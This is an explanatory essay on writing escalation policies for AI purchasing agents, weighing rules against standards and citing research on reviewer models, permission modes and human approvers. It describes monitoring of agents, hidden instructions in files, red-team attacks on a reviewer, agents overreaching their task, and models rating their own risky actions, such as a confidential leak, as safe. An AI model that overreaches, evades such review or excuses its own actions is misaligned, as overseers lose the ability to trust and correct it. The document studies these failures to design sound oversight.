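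Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a content moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each post and sends the post to people when the verdicts differ. An agent could likewise paraphrase an escalation clause and ask whenever two wordings lead to different actions. This method catches only readings that change with the wording. Rhodes had a model extract the same facts from a record five times and found that the consistency of its answers predicted which conditions needed judgment no better than chance. That test covered only 20 conditions, but it suggests that a model can repeat the same misreading every time.

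### A clause on its own and inside a policy

A clause that passes the test alone may still fail inside the full policy. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 500 conversations against 57 short rules based on OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour, first one rule at a time and then all 57 together. Depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly for between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. One of the affected rules was "act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy", which is close to an escalation clause.

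In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot gave doses and a recommendation. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the response as a violation of the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

The researchers also compared each model's verdict on a whole set of rules with the verdict implied by its separate judgments, counting a set as broken if any rule in it was. The two verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% of those with 57. The rise may be partly arithmetic, since 57 separate judgments give a model more chances to find a violation by mistake. A more lenient verdict on the whole set isn't always an error either, because one rule can properly limit another. But if a model applies an escalation clause less strictly when it appears among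 other clauses, the agent will miss escalations that the test led the clause's author to expect.

The author should therefore run the same cases twice, once with the clause alone and once with the whole policy, and look at every answer that changes. Telling the models to go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency for three of the six models and increased it for two. Stating explicitly which rules take priority and which have exemptions was more promising. When one model rewrote the rules to include these statements, 17.8% to 21.4% of new conversations became consistent, and 4% became inconsistent.

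### When to leave a clause vague

Some clauses aren't worth making precise. Suppose borderline cases under the deletion clause come up twice a month and the agent asks about all of them. At $10 each, the reviews cost $240 a year. If rewriting and retesting the clause took 20 hours and cost $2,000, the work would take more than eight years to pay off.

A clause such as "ask before anything that would embarrass us with a customer" may also be better left vague, because a more precise version would probably cover fewer of the mistakes it is meant to catch. The manager's own answers can help show whether to make it more precise. If the manager answers the same cases again two weeks later and many answers change, there is no settled view for the wording to capture.

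Ease of agreement is a weaker reason for vague wording. Dong and colleagues tested the common idea that vagueness helps opposing sides compromise. In four public discussions on an online voting platform, vaguer statements didn't reliably win more support across the two main camps. In a separate experiment with statements that an AI system wrote for small groups, fewer people strongly agreed with the vaguer ones, and few opponents changed their minds. These are correlations from political debates, but a purchasing manager and a finance department that disagree about a limit may be no happier with a clause that doesn't specify one.

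A policy that keeps a vague clause should also tell the agent to ask when two reasonable readings lead to different actions, as the purchasing standard already does. Most of the remaining disagreement then leads to a $10 review instead of a missed escalation, provided the agent notices both readings. The agent is more likely to notice them if the policy lists the cases on which the test readers disagreed. The policy should also name the person who decides doubtful cases, so that their rulings can gradually settle what the clause means.

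## Choosing who makes the judgment

A named person can decide only the doubtful cases that reach them. Someone else must first recognise that a case is doubtful, and the form of the command largely determines who does this.

### Who judges under a rule and under a standard

A manager who writes "ask before any order above $500" decides in advance which orders need approval. The agent only has to compare each order's total with the limit. If $500 turns out to be too high, the mistake is the manager's.

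"Ask when the manager would want to be asked" leaves the judgment to whoever applies it. The company can give that job to the agent, to a reviewer model (a separate AI model that checks the agent's proposed actions), to a person who answers each request as it arrives, or to a person who looks at the orders afterwards.

The agent costs least and has already looked up the supplier and the budget. But it has to judge whether its own judgment needs review, and the error that makes an order bad can also hide the need to ask. If the agent mistakes a duplicate for the regular monthly order, for example, it might put the chance of an objection at 0.1% and go ahead. Rewording the standard wouldn't help, because the agent applied it correctly to facts it got wrong. The agent does better when it knows what information is missing, such as the date of the last order.

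A rule reduces this problem. Under the $500 limit, a $2,000 duplicate goes to the manager even when the agent is sure that nothing is wrong. But the agent still has to classify its own action. For example, it must decide whether a $450 pump and its $120 fitting are one order or two. Human agents also have to use judgment when following rules. Kolt notes that, under the Restatement of Agency, even a detailed and unambiguous instruction leaves the agent to decide what to do when the time comes.

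Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* measured how often such classification fails. A model read the descriptions of 120 software tools and labelled what each could do, such as spend money or delete something, and Yan simulated rules that banned each kind of action. Because of wrong labels, the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Referring the model's low-confidence labels to a person cut the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones is probably lower.

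Ordinary software can take over some of the classification. If the payment system totals each order and holds any above $500, the agent's reading of the price no longer matters, although the agent still decides how to divide its purchases into orders.

### Why an agent judges its own work too kindly

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate an action more favourably when it appears to be their own. They showed ten models the same actions, either in a fresh conversation as something the user had supplied or as part of the model's own earlier reply. The actions included bug fixes, insecure code and risky responses to emails. Models tended to rate an action as more correct or less dangerous when it was in their own reply. Simply telling a model that it had written the action had little effect.

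The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action, and it raised the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones. For bug fixes, the researchers used tests to see which ones worked, then scored how well a model's ratings separated working fixes from broken ones, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The score was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its fix in its next reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply.

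Some of the changes were much larger. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

These were ratings of risk and correctness, not decisions about when to ask, so applying them to escalation is an inference. It suggests that a purchasing agent shouldn't decide whether to ask in the same conversation in which it chose the order. The company can instead open a new conversation, supply the order and the relevant records, and have the decision made there.

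The result also affects how a company tests its agent. If the test uses past orders that people placed, the agent may judge them more accurately than it will judge its own. The company should collect the agent's estimates while the agent is choosing the orders.

### Handing the judgment to a reviewer model

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes auto mode as one in which a second model reviews actions "instead of you". Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode.

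The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with persuasive reasoning. Anthropic also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, in case they contain hidden instructions. When the company showed the reviewer the explanations and files in a test, it did worse at stopping actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A reviewer that saw only the actions missed the fewest harmful ones, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

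This independence limits what the reviewer can check. If the agent cancels a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. A purchasing reviewer with the same restrictions would approve a duplicate order because nothing in the order itself looks wrong. To catch the duplicate, the reviewer needs its own access to the order history.

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter, set to err on the side of blocking, checks each action, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The 0.4% and 17% error rates from Anthropic's tests are for both stages combined, and are compared in the table with the rates for the filter alone.

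| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

For coding, Anthropic preferred the second version because needless blocks would interrupt long tasks. The purchasing company might prefer the first. If the same error rates held for its orders and an attentive manager reviewed every blocked order, the filter alone would send the manager about 102 orders a week, miss 1.3 bad ones, and cost $2,340. Both stages would send 21, miss 3.4, and cost about $3,600. These figures leave out the cost of running the model, and both miss rates are based on only 52 overreaching actions.

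In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. One earlier approval doesn't give standing permission either. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

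So the reviewer was good at judging whether an action was destructive, which resembles applying a rule, and bad at judging whether the principal had agreed to it, which needs a standard. A manager can make the second judgment easier by recording what each approval covers. "Up to 40 pumps from this supplier, before the end of March" gives a reviewer much more information than "fine, go ahead".

When this reviewer blocks an action, the refusal usually goes back to the agent, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, rather than to the user. Claude Code turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the task if no user is present. The agent may also choose to ask after a single refusal. A needless block therefore usually sets the agent back by only one attempt, but the principal may never hear that the agent tried something they would have wanted to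 discuss.

### The person at the prompt

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a planted dangerous command. Anthropic also tested the reviewer on the same commands. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured, and the planted commands never ran.

The reviewer blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, while the testers blocked 143. The testers' rate fell in long sessions, but the reviewer's didn't. The testers approved 800 of the commands that the reviewer blocked and caught only six of the 116 that it missed. If both had judged every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers added very little.

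Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had little at stake. The commands were obviously dangerous, which probably helped the reviewer, since it missed 11% of them but 17% of real overreach. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a judge that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

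Apollo Research, a British safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who carefully checks every action.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, which had no institutional or employer sponsorship, although its reviewer was an Anthropic model. Yan recruited 113 adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. The participants used one of three arrangements:

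| Arrangement | Overreaching actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% |
| Approve the actions that a reviewer model escalated | 53.9% |
| Write standing rules in advance | 39.6% |

The conditions were easier for participants than Anthropic's were. Participants saw at most 18 requests, written in plain language with the amounts and recipients, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some overreach was also mild enough that a user might reasonably have welcomed it. For example, over 80% of participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. A purchasing manager sees one bad order in 50 and may get hundreds of requests, so in those respects the manager is closer to Anthropic's testers.

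The reviewer in Yan's second arrangement escalated all seven overreaching actions, and people then approved 46% of them. A reviewer that refers doubtful actions to a person can therefore do only as well on them as that person does.

The same is true of the purchasing example. If the manager stops only 13.6% of the bad orders, always asking costs $27,280 a week, compared with $20,000 for never asking. The table applies the same catch rate to selective policies. The reviewer's row uses the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage check. The costs of both selective policies include $2,500 a week for the model's reasoning and the manager's later checks.

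| Who chooses the orders the manager sees | Requests per week | Weekly cost if the manager stops every bad order they see | Weekly cost if the manager stops 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one (never ask) | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| No one (always ask) | 1,000 | $10,000 | $27,280 |
| The agent, applying the standard | 60 | $7,100 | $20,920 |
| A reviewer model | 21 | $6,110 | $20,450 |

If the manager is inattentive, no policy beats never asking. Asking about every order is better than never asking only if the manager stops more than half of the bad orders. That threshold falls to about 19% when the agent chooses which orders to ask about, and to about 16% when the reviewer chooses. A manager who gets 21 requests a week, most of them bad, should also find it easier to stop bad orders than one who gets 1,000.

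If the manager approves almost everything, the company would do better to let the reviewer's refusals stand. It would lose about four good orders a week but avoid the 16 or 17 bad ones that the reviewer stopped.

### Asking about the plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan describes a whole approach, in terms closer to the user's own goal, before the agent has done much work. A permission request shows a single command in the middle of a task that the user wants finished.

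People who reject two plans in five must be reading at least some of them, but the approval rate for single requests doesn't show that people read those. The gap in rejection rates doesn't show that people catch 13 times as many dangers in plans, because many rejections probably ask for a different approach to harmless work, and a plan gives the user more to disagree with.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggest another reason to ask earlier. The paper recommends, among other things, letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. A manager who refuses an order for 12 pumps may mean that the price is too high or that the workshop doesn't need pumps at all. After a bare "no", the agent may reasonably try another supplier, but if the manager rejects the plan to restock pumps, the agent should not order them from anyone.

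A purchasing agent could send the manager a plan for each workshop instead of a request for each order. Suppose it sends 20 plans a week, each listing about 50 orders by part, supplier and total, and the manager spends ten minutes on each plan. The reviews would cost about $330 a week, compared with $10,000 for reviewing every order. The manager would probably notice some duplicates more easily, because two orders for the same part would appear in one list instead of in requests a day apart. But wrong part numbers would be harder to spot among 50 lines.

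An approved plan covers only what it lists, so the policy has to require the agent to ask again before departing from the plan. The approval also gives a reviewer model the clear record of consent that it otherwise lacks.

### Judging after the first move

A principal who waits to see what an agent proposes can learn from the proposal. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) analyse this advantage in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, using a model of a regulator and the banks it supervises. The model assumes that only the banks know what compliance would cost them, whereas Kaplow compares the costs of finding information before and after people act.

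The regulator must set one capital requirement for all banks. In their numerical example, extra capital brings the public a benefit of 0.5 per bank. It costs some banks 0.1 and others 1, so the requirement is worthwhile only if more than about 56% of banks have low costs:

(1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.56

The regulator considers every value of the share from 0 to 100% equally likely. Its best guess is 50%, so if it has to write a rule now, it won't require the extra capital, and the expected gain is zero.

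Under a standard, the regulator at first announces only that banks must take due care. Low-cost banks raise their capital in anticipation and high-cost banks don't. The regulator counts the banks that raised capital and then sets the requirement. Banks that guessed wrong pay 0.05 to change course, but the expected gain is still 0.076 per bank. When the regulator is less uncertain, so that shares near 50% are more likely, the gain falls to 0.046. If changing course costs more than the extra capital costs a low-cost bank, every bank makes the same first move and the regulator learns nothing.

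The result changes when there is only one bank. The bank knows that its first move will shape the requirement, so in the model the regulator learns nothing about the bank's costs from that move. If changing course is expensive, the bank holds little capital and the regulator allows it, because forcing a change would do more harm than good. A rule announced in advance prevents this, although a standard can still do better when changing course is only moderately expensive.

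Applying the model to AI agents is an inference, but it would favour judging an agent's draft over writing a rule in advance. Suppose the agent drafts an order with an expensive supplier because the cheaper one can't deliver until May. A manager writing a rule in January couldn't have known about the delay, but can see it in the draft and easily change the order.

Once the agent has placed the order, the manager has less choice. If cancelling a $2,000 order costs $300, a manager who could have saved $200 elsewhere will now keep it. The agent has in effect made the decision, even if it didn't intend to. The policy should therefore have the agent stop at the last point where changing course is cheap, such as just before checkout or while the supplier will still cancel the order for free.

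Kotowski and colleagues' case of many small banks also resembles that of a company that runs one purchasing agent for each of 50 workshops. If 40 of the agents separately choose the more expensive supplier, the manager might conclude that the cheaper one is unreliable. But in Kotowski and colleagues' model, each bank acts on its own private information. Fifty agents that run on the same AI model may misread the situation in the same way, so the 40 matching choices could all come from the same mistake.

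### The auditor afterwards

An auditor reviews decisions after they have been carried out, and so can rarely prevent a loss. When the purchasing agent applies the standard, it lets through 940 orders a week, four of them bad. The manager's weekly check of 200 of those orders will find fewer than one of the four on average, so the main reason to spend $2,000 on it is to measure how well the agent, the reviewer model or the person at the prompt is judging. The check can also prevent some losses if the manager reads orders while the supplier will still cancel them.

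Auditors also overlook mistakes that cause no visible failure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it.

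A purchasing auditor who checks only that an order has a valid supplier and a correct total will miss a duplicate, because a duplicate passes both checks. The auditor needs a specific test for each harm the policy is meant to prevent, such as a search for other recent orders of the same part.

The auditor shouldn't be the person who approved the orders. Khullar and colleagues compare their finding about models to older research on people, who tend to judge their own past choices more favourably. A manager auditing their own approvals has a similar problem to an agent reviewing its own work.

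### Who answers for a mistake

If the agent lets a bad $90 order through under the $500 rule, it has followed its instructions, and the person who set the limit is responsible for the gap in the rule. If it lets a $600 order through, whoever runs the agent is responsible for the failure. The order records show which happened.

Under a standard, the same bad order may involve no clear breach. The manager thinks the agent should have asked, the agent judged that the manager wouldn't mind, and people could disagree about whether that judgment was reasonable. A human buyer would have to defend the decision, but an AI agent can't bear the consequences in the same way. Kolt points out that the Restatement recognises only individuals, organisations and others with legal capacity as agents, and that bonuses and penalties designed for people don't readily work on software. Responsibility then falls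 on the company, which has to decide who inside it answers for letting the agent judge.

Responsibility seems to pass to the person who approves a request. Participants in Yan's third arrangement chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, which left most decisions until the assistant made a request. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, yet they reported about as much sense of control as the other groups, which had stopped more overreaching actions. Choosing "ask" as the cautious option may therefore shift blame to the approver without reducing harm.

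Agency law suggests a limit on the approver's responsibility. Human agents must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know, and they bear the burden of showing that they disclosed enough. By analogy, a manager who approves "12 pumps, $1,900" shouldn't be held responsible for a duplicate order if the request didn't mention the duplication. A manager who gets 1,000 requests a week also shouldn't be solely responsible for the 17 bad orders they miss, because somebody else decided to send that many requests.

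Responsibility is easiest to lose when one agent hands work to another. In agency law, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Software can't be held responsible in that way, and the subagent may treat the first agent's instructions as if they came from the principal. Anthropic therefore has its reviewer check the task at handover, when the reviewer can still compare it with what the user asked for. A purchasing agent that delegates the search for a new supplier should pass on the escalation policy with the task, and the company should name one person who is responsible for both agents.

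## Combining rules and standards in one policy

A company can also use rules for some decisions and a standard for others within one policy. Rules are easy to apply and work even when the agent misjudges a case, while a standard covers cases that nobody listed. Anthropic's auto mode combines the two by exempting some actions under fixed rules and having a model judge others.

### Ways to mix the forms

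The simplest mixture uses rules for actions the agent should always or never ask about, and a standard for the rest, which it judges case by case. Which group an order belongs in depends on how often similar orders turn out to be bad. If 16% of a group are bad and each bad order loses $1,000, skipping a $10 review loses $160 on average. If 0.3% are bad, judging each order could prevent at most about $3 of losses per order, which hardly covers the cost of the agent's reasoning and the manager's later checks. If about 1% are bad, always asking and never asking both cost about $10 an order, so judging each order can save the most.

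A presumption is an answer that stands unless something shows it to be wrong. "Ask before any order above $500 unless the manager approved the same order last month" presumes that the agent should ask. "Go ahead with any order below $500 unless something about it would worry the manager" presumes that it should act. In the purchasing example, a missed escalation costs 100 times as much as a needless one, so the presumption in favor of asking should be hard to overcome. Only a fact in the company's records should overcome it, while any real doubt should overcome the presumption in favor of acting.

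A list of factors specifies what the agent should consider without fixing the result. Diver's complaint that such lists give little guidance when nobody has weighted the factors applies here too. Lawyers also sometimes read a list in a statute as complete, on the theory that a legislature that names some things means to leave out others. An agent may read "consider the price, the supplier and the budget" in the same way and ignore the delivery address, so the policy's author should say when the factors are only examples.

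In law, a safe harbour describes conduct that automatically satisfies a vaguer requirement. People who act outside it haven't necessarily broken the law, but they still have to meet the general requirement. A purchasing policy could likewise tell the agent to ask whenever the manager would want to be asked, and add that the manager doesn't want to be asked about repeat orders at the last approved price. The agent and the auditor can then be certain that no question is needed for those orders. But a dishonest supplier who knows the rule can make a fraudulent invoice look like a repeat order at that price, so that the agent won't ask about it.

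A policy can let a reviewer model judge each action while setting fixed limits on counts. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the reviewer needlessly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, independently of one another, three needless blocks in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries, and 20 would take about 5,000 actions. In practice, an agent often responds to a needless block by trying something similar, so needless blocks will cluster. Whether the refusals are warranted or needless, a person should probably look into them. A limit on refusals doesn't stop harmful actions that the reviewer approves, so a policy also needs a limit on how much the agent can do without asking.

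A single command can also combine a rule and a standard. In *Rules and Standards*, Schlag (1985) separates the trigger of a legal command from its response. A $10 fine for any sound above 70 decibels has a fixed trigger and a fixed response. A court's power to stop "excessive" noise where the harm justifies it leaves both to judgment. An escalation standard has a vague trigger and a fixed response, because the agent has to stop once it decides that the manager would want a say. A company could make the response flexible instead, for example by letting the agent ask, place the order and report it, or wait a day. The agent would then have to make two judgments, both of which the auditor would have to check.

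### A number that starts the inquiry

American accounting has long combined a number with a standard. An error in a company's financial statements is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable reader. To avoid judging every error this way, companies and auditors developed a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% was immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as theft by senior managers.

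*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, gives an example in which errors overstate a company's net income by 4%. The managers and auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The Commission's staff say they can't assume this. The 5% figure may support a preliminary assumption that an error is unlikely to matter, but the managers and auditor still have to consider all the relevant circumstances.

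The bulletin gives a non-exhaustive list of circumstances that can make a small error material, such as when the error turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, increases managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. Readers of the accounts have reason to care about each of these largely regardless of the error's size.

The staff also expected investors to regard it as significant if managers deliberately misstated earnings by just less than a percentage threshold. Intent doesn't make an error material by itself, but it can be strong evidence of materiality, since managers are unlikely to manipulate an amount they think nobody cares about. Similarly, if someone in a workshop cuts a request from $560 to $499, the agent has a reason to ask about it.

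Small errors can add up, so under the bulletin companies must consider each error separately and then all of them together, including small errors that recur from year to year. They can't excuse a material error by pointing to another that cancels it out. A company that materially overstates its revenue has misleading accounts even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves the profit correct.

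Applying the bulletin to AI agents is an inference. According to its text in the Federal Register (1999), the staff didn't intend it as definitive guidance even on materiality in other settings, such as judging an auditor's independence. But "ask above $500" has the same weakness as the 5% figure if an agent infers that everything below $500 is fine. A policy can avoid this by adding that the agent may still need to ask about an order below the limit, and by listing circumstances that make a small order important, such as a first purchase from a supplier or an unusual delivery address.

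Under this approach, a company can't know in advance that a 4% error is safe. The 5% figure only starts an inquiry, so managers can also judge errors well above it to be immaterial, and they often do, for instance because earnings were unusually low that year. An agent trying to finish its task might find similar reasons not to ask about a $700 order. The agent should therefore have to ask about any order above the purchasing limit, and it may still ask about smaller ones.

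Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024) reports that experts thought the bulletin had fared well after 25 years. One of them, Lynn Turner, is not a neutral judge, because he was the SEC chief accountant behind the bulletin.

### Where two AI developers stand

AI developers face the same choice on a larger scale, because their instructions have to cover almost anything a model might do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which guides the training of Anthropic's Claude models, sets out the company's position. It says that clear rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot. Such rules also don't depend on the model's good sense, and they make the model harder to manipulate. But rules often fail to cover a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose.

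Anthropic generally prefers cultivating Claude's judgment to giving it rules, and compares Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. It favours rules when errors would be so severe that predictability is critical, when individual judgment may not be robust, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also lists a few things Claude should never do.

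A request to send a supplier's payment to a new bank account shows how these conditions apply to escalation. The company may never recover a payment to a criminal, the agent may be unable to tell a forged email from a real one, and a criminal has a strong incentive to make the email persuasive. All three conditions favour a rule here, but none applies strongly to a $60 order of gloves from the usual supplier.

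One objection to relying on judgment is that it blurs what counts as a violation, because an agent that applies a standard badly can usually point to some consideration that favoured its choice. Askell and colleagues accept that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

They reply that narrow rules without explanations can generalise badly, because training a model on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. Their example is a model that has learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might conclude that it puts protecting itself ahead of the person's needs, and act accordingly elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an agent trained to ask about every order above $500, however routine, might learn that the point of asking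 is to avoid blame.

Anthropic describes this as its present understanding, and the constitution doesn't cite an experiment. The reply is also about training. A company that writes a limit into its agent's instructions, or has its payment system enforce one, doesn't change the model, so the reply is a weak objection to ordinary escalation rules. The remedy of explaining the rule is still worth adopting. "Ask before paying into a new bank account, because criminals impersonate suppliers" gives the agent a reason to ask when a supplier wants payment through an unfamiliar app, a case the rule doesn't mention.

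OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its public description of how its models should behave, requires an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". This scope covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, such as spending money, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI recommends a partly structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, latest time, maximum cost and free text. Software can check whether an agent has exceeded the maximum cost, but somebody has to interpret the free text.

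In one example, a user asks for flights, a hotel and local transport for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000, a 24-hour deadline and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. Once the user agrees, the assistant can choose among hotels near the meetings, but it has to ask before going over $4,000, even for a better hotel.

OpenAI allows no exceptions to the scope, even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. The agent must report the problem and ask for a wider scope. Each scope must also include a time after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope, and any agent it delegates work to must keep to the same scope. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming every request.

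OpenAI gave its reasons in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). It argued that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but can't determine how to trade one value against another. It also argued that people need a public text that they can debate and use to test models. The company therefore expects ambiguity to cause more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

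Anthropic treats Claude's capability as a reason to trust its judgment, while OpenAI treats growing capability as a reason for clearer instructions. Both can be right, because a better agent makes fewer mistakes but people also give it more important work. Suppose a new purchasing agent lowers the chance of an objection to a typical order from 1% to 0.5%, and the company then lets it buy machinery, where a mistake costs $5,000 instead of $1,000. The expected loss from not asking rises from $10 an order to $25. The better agent should ask about more of its orders, unless the company keeps it on the old kind of order.

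Neither company relies only on rules or only on standards. OpenAI concedes that explicit rules can't capture everything that matters and that reliability will increasingly depend on skills such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding bad surprises. Its Model Spec combines hard rules, which users and developers can't override, with defaults and with rubrics, which list considerations to weigh in unclear cases. The defaults come in two strengths. Context can override a default about tone, but only an explicit instruction can override one about truthfulness. Escalation limits should be defaults of the stronger kind, so that an agent doesn't treat a hurried message from the manager as permission to exceed them.

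OpenAI moved further towards judgment in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganises the guidance around five values. OpenAI asks models to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

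In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the order of authority basically unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks the document is still a set of rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasizes character, and that the gap between them may have widened. Two changes are relevant to escalation. The section on controlling side effects is now a default that users can explicitly override, although this may make little practical difference. The new version also bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly.

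One of OpenAI's new examples is a mixed escalation policy. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one if the bank details have changed.

### Whether arguments about form can be decisive

Legal scholars made most of these arguments long before AI developers did, and some concluded that the arguments can't settle the choice between rules and standards. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, argued that the case for either form rests on contestable assumptions about how people behave. Kennedy also linked the choice to people's values, with rules appealing to those who stress self-reliance and standards to those who stress duties to others. People who disagree about which form to use may therefore be disagreeing about these values.

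Schlag argues that the arguments for rules and for standards come in matching pairs. A rule's certainty lets honest people plan, but it also shows everyone else how close to the line they can go. A standard lets a judge do justice in an unusual case, but the same flexibility lets a biased judge do injustice. Because each side can always answer the other, listing virtues and vices never settles which form is better.

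The economic reply is that one of two opposing arguments can outweigh the other. By Kaplow's reasoning about frequency, a detailed rule is soon worth the effort of writing for 52,000 ordinary orders a year, but realistically never for 50 emergency repairs a year. Schlag's pairs show that neither rules nor standards are always better, but a drafter can choose between them for each type of decision.

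The reply is weaker when people disagree about the aim. If the finance department wants a $200 limit and the workshops want the agent to use its judgment, their apparent disagreement about rules and standards may really be about who controls spending. Kennedy's point then applies, and no estimate of drafting costs will settle the dispute. The company has to decide how much a delayed repair matters compared with an unwanted purchase before it chooses the form of the policy.

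### A four-layer policy for the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing manager has settled those questions and writes a policy with four layers.

| Layer | Instruction | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Ask before any order from a supplier that is new, under review or has changed its bank details. Ask before reordering a part within 14 days, and before any order above $1,000, including tax, delivery and the first year of a subscription. | The payment system |
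| Never ask | Don't ask about orders on the standing list if the supplier, part and quantity match, the price is no more than 5% above the listed one, and at least 25 days have passed since the last order. | The payment system |
| Judge the rest | Check the supplier, the budget and recent orders. Ask if there is more than a 1% chance that the manager would object, or if the instructions have two reasonable meanings that lead to different orders. | The agent, in a new conversation |
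| Daily limits | Without the manager's approval, place no more than 10 orders, or $3,000 worth, with any one supplier in a day. Stop after the manager refuses three requests in a row. | The payment system |

The three layers of rules could be fields in a record like the one OpenAI recommends, with the third layer as free text.

Some orders fall under two layers, so the policy also has to state which one takes priority. The standing list overrides the $1,000 limit, so the agent doesn't ask about the $2,000 of printer paper every month. The list overrides nothing else in the first layer, because otherwise the agent could pay a criminal for any regular order after a forged change of bank details. The daily limits override everything.

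The table shows how the policy handles six orders.

| Order | Layer that decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 of printer paper, on the standing list and last ordered 30 days ago | Never ask | The agent places the order |
| A $90 seal that the same workshop ordered three days ago | Always ask | The agent asks, and the manager refuses the duplicate |
| $300 of filters on the standing list, from a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday | Always ask | The agent asks |
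| $700 of valves, a type of part where the manager objected to three of the last 400 orders | Judge the rest | The agent estimates a 0.75% chance of an objection and places the order |
| A $450 pump for a workshop that closes next month | Judge the rest | The agent estimates a 30% chance of an objection and asks |
| A $180 bearing, the 11th different bearing from one supplier today | Daily limits | The agent stops and asks |

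The payment system catches the duplicate seal even if the agent has mistaken it for a regular monthly order.

Asking the manager about the filters helps only if the request mentions the new bank account. A manager who sees only "filters, $300, usual supplier" will approve it. The manager also needs another way to check the account, such as calling the supplier on a number already in the company's records, because replying to the email would only reach whoever sent it.

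The standard is meant for orders like the valves and the pump. No rule covers workshops that are about to close, and the company's records on valves give the agent a good reason not to ask about a $700 order.

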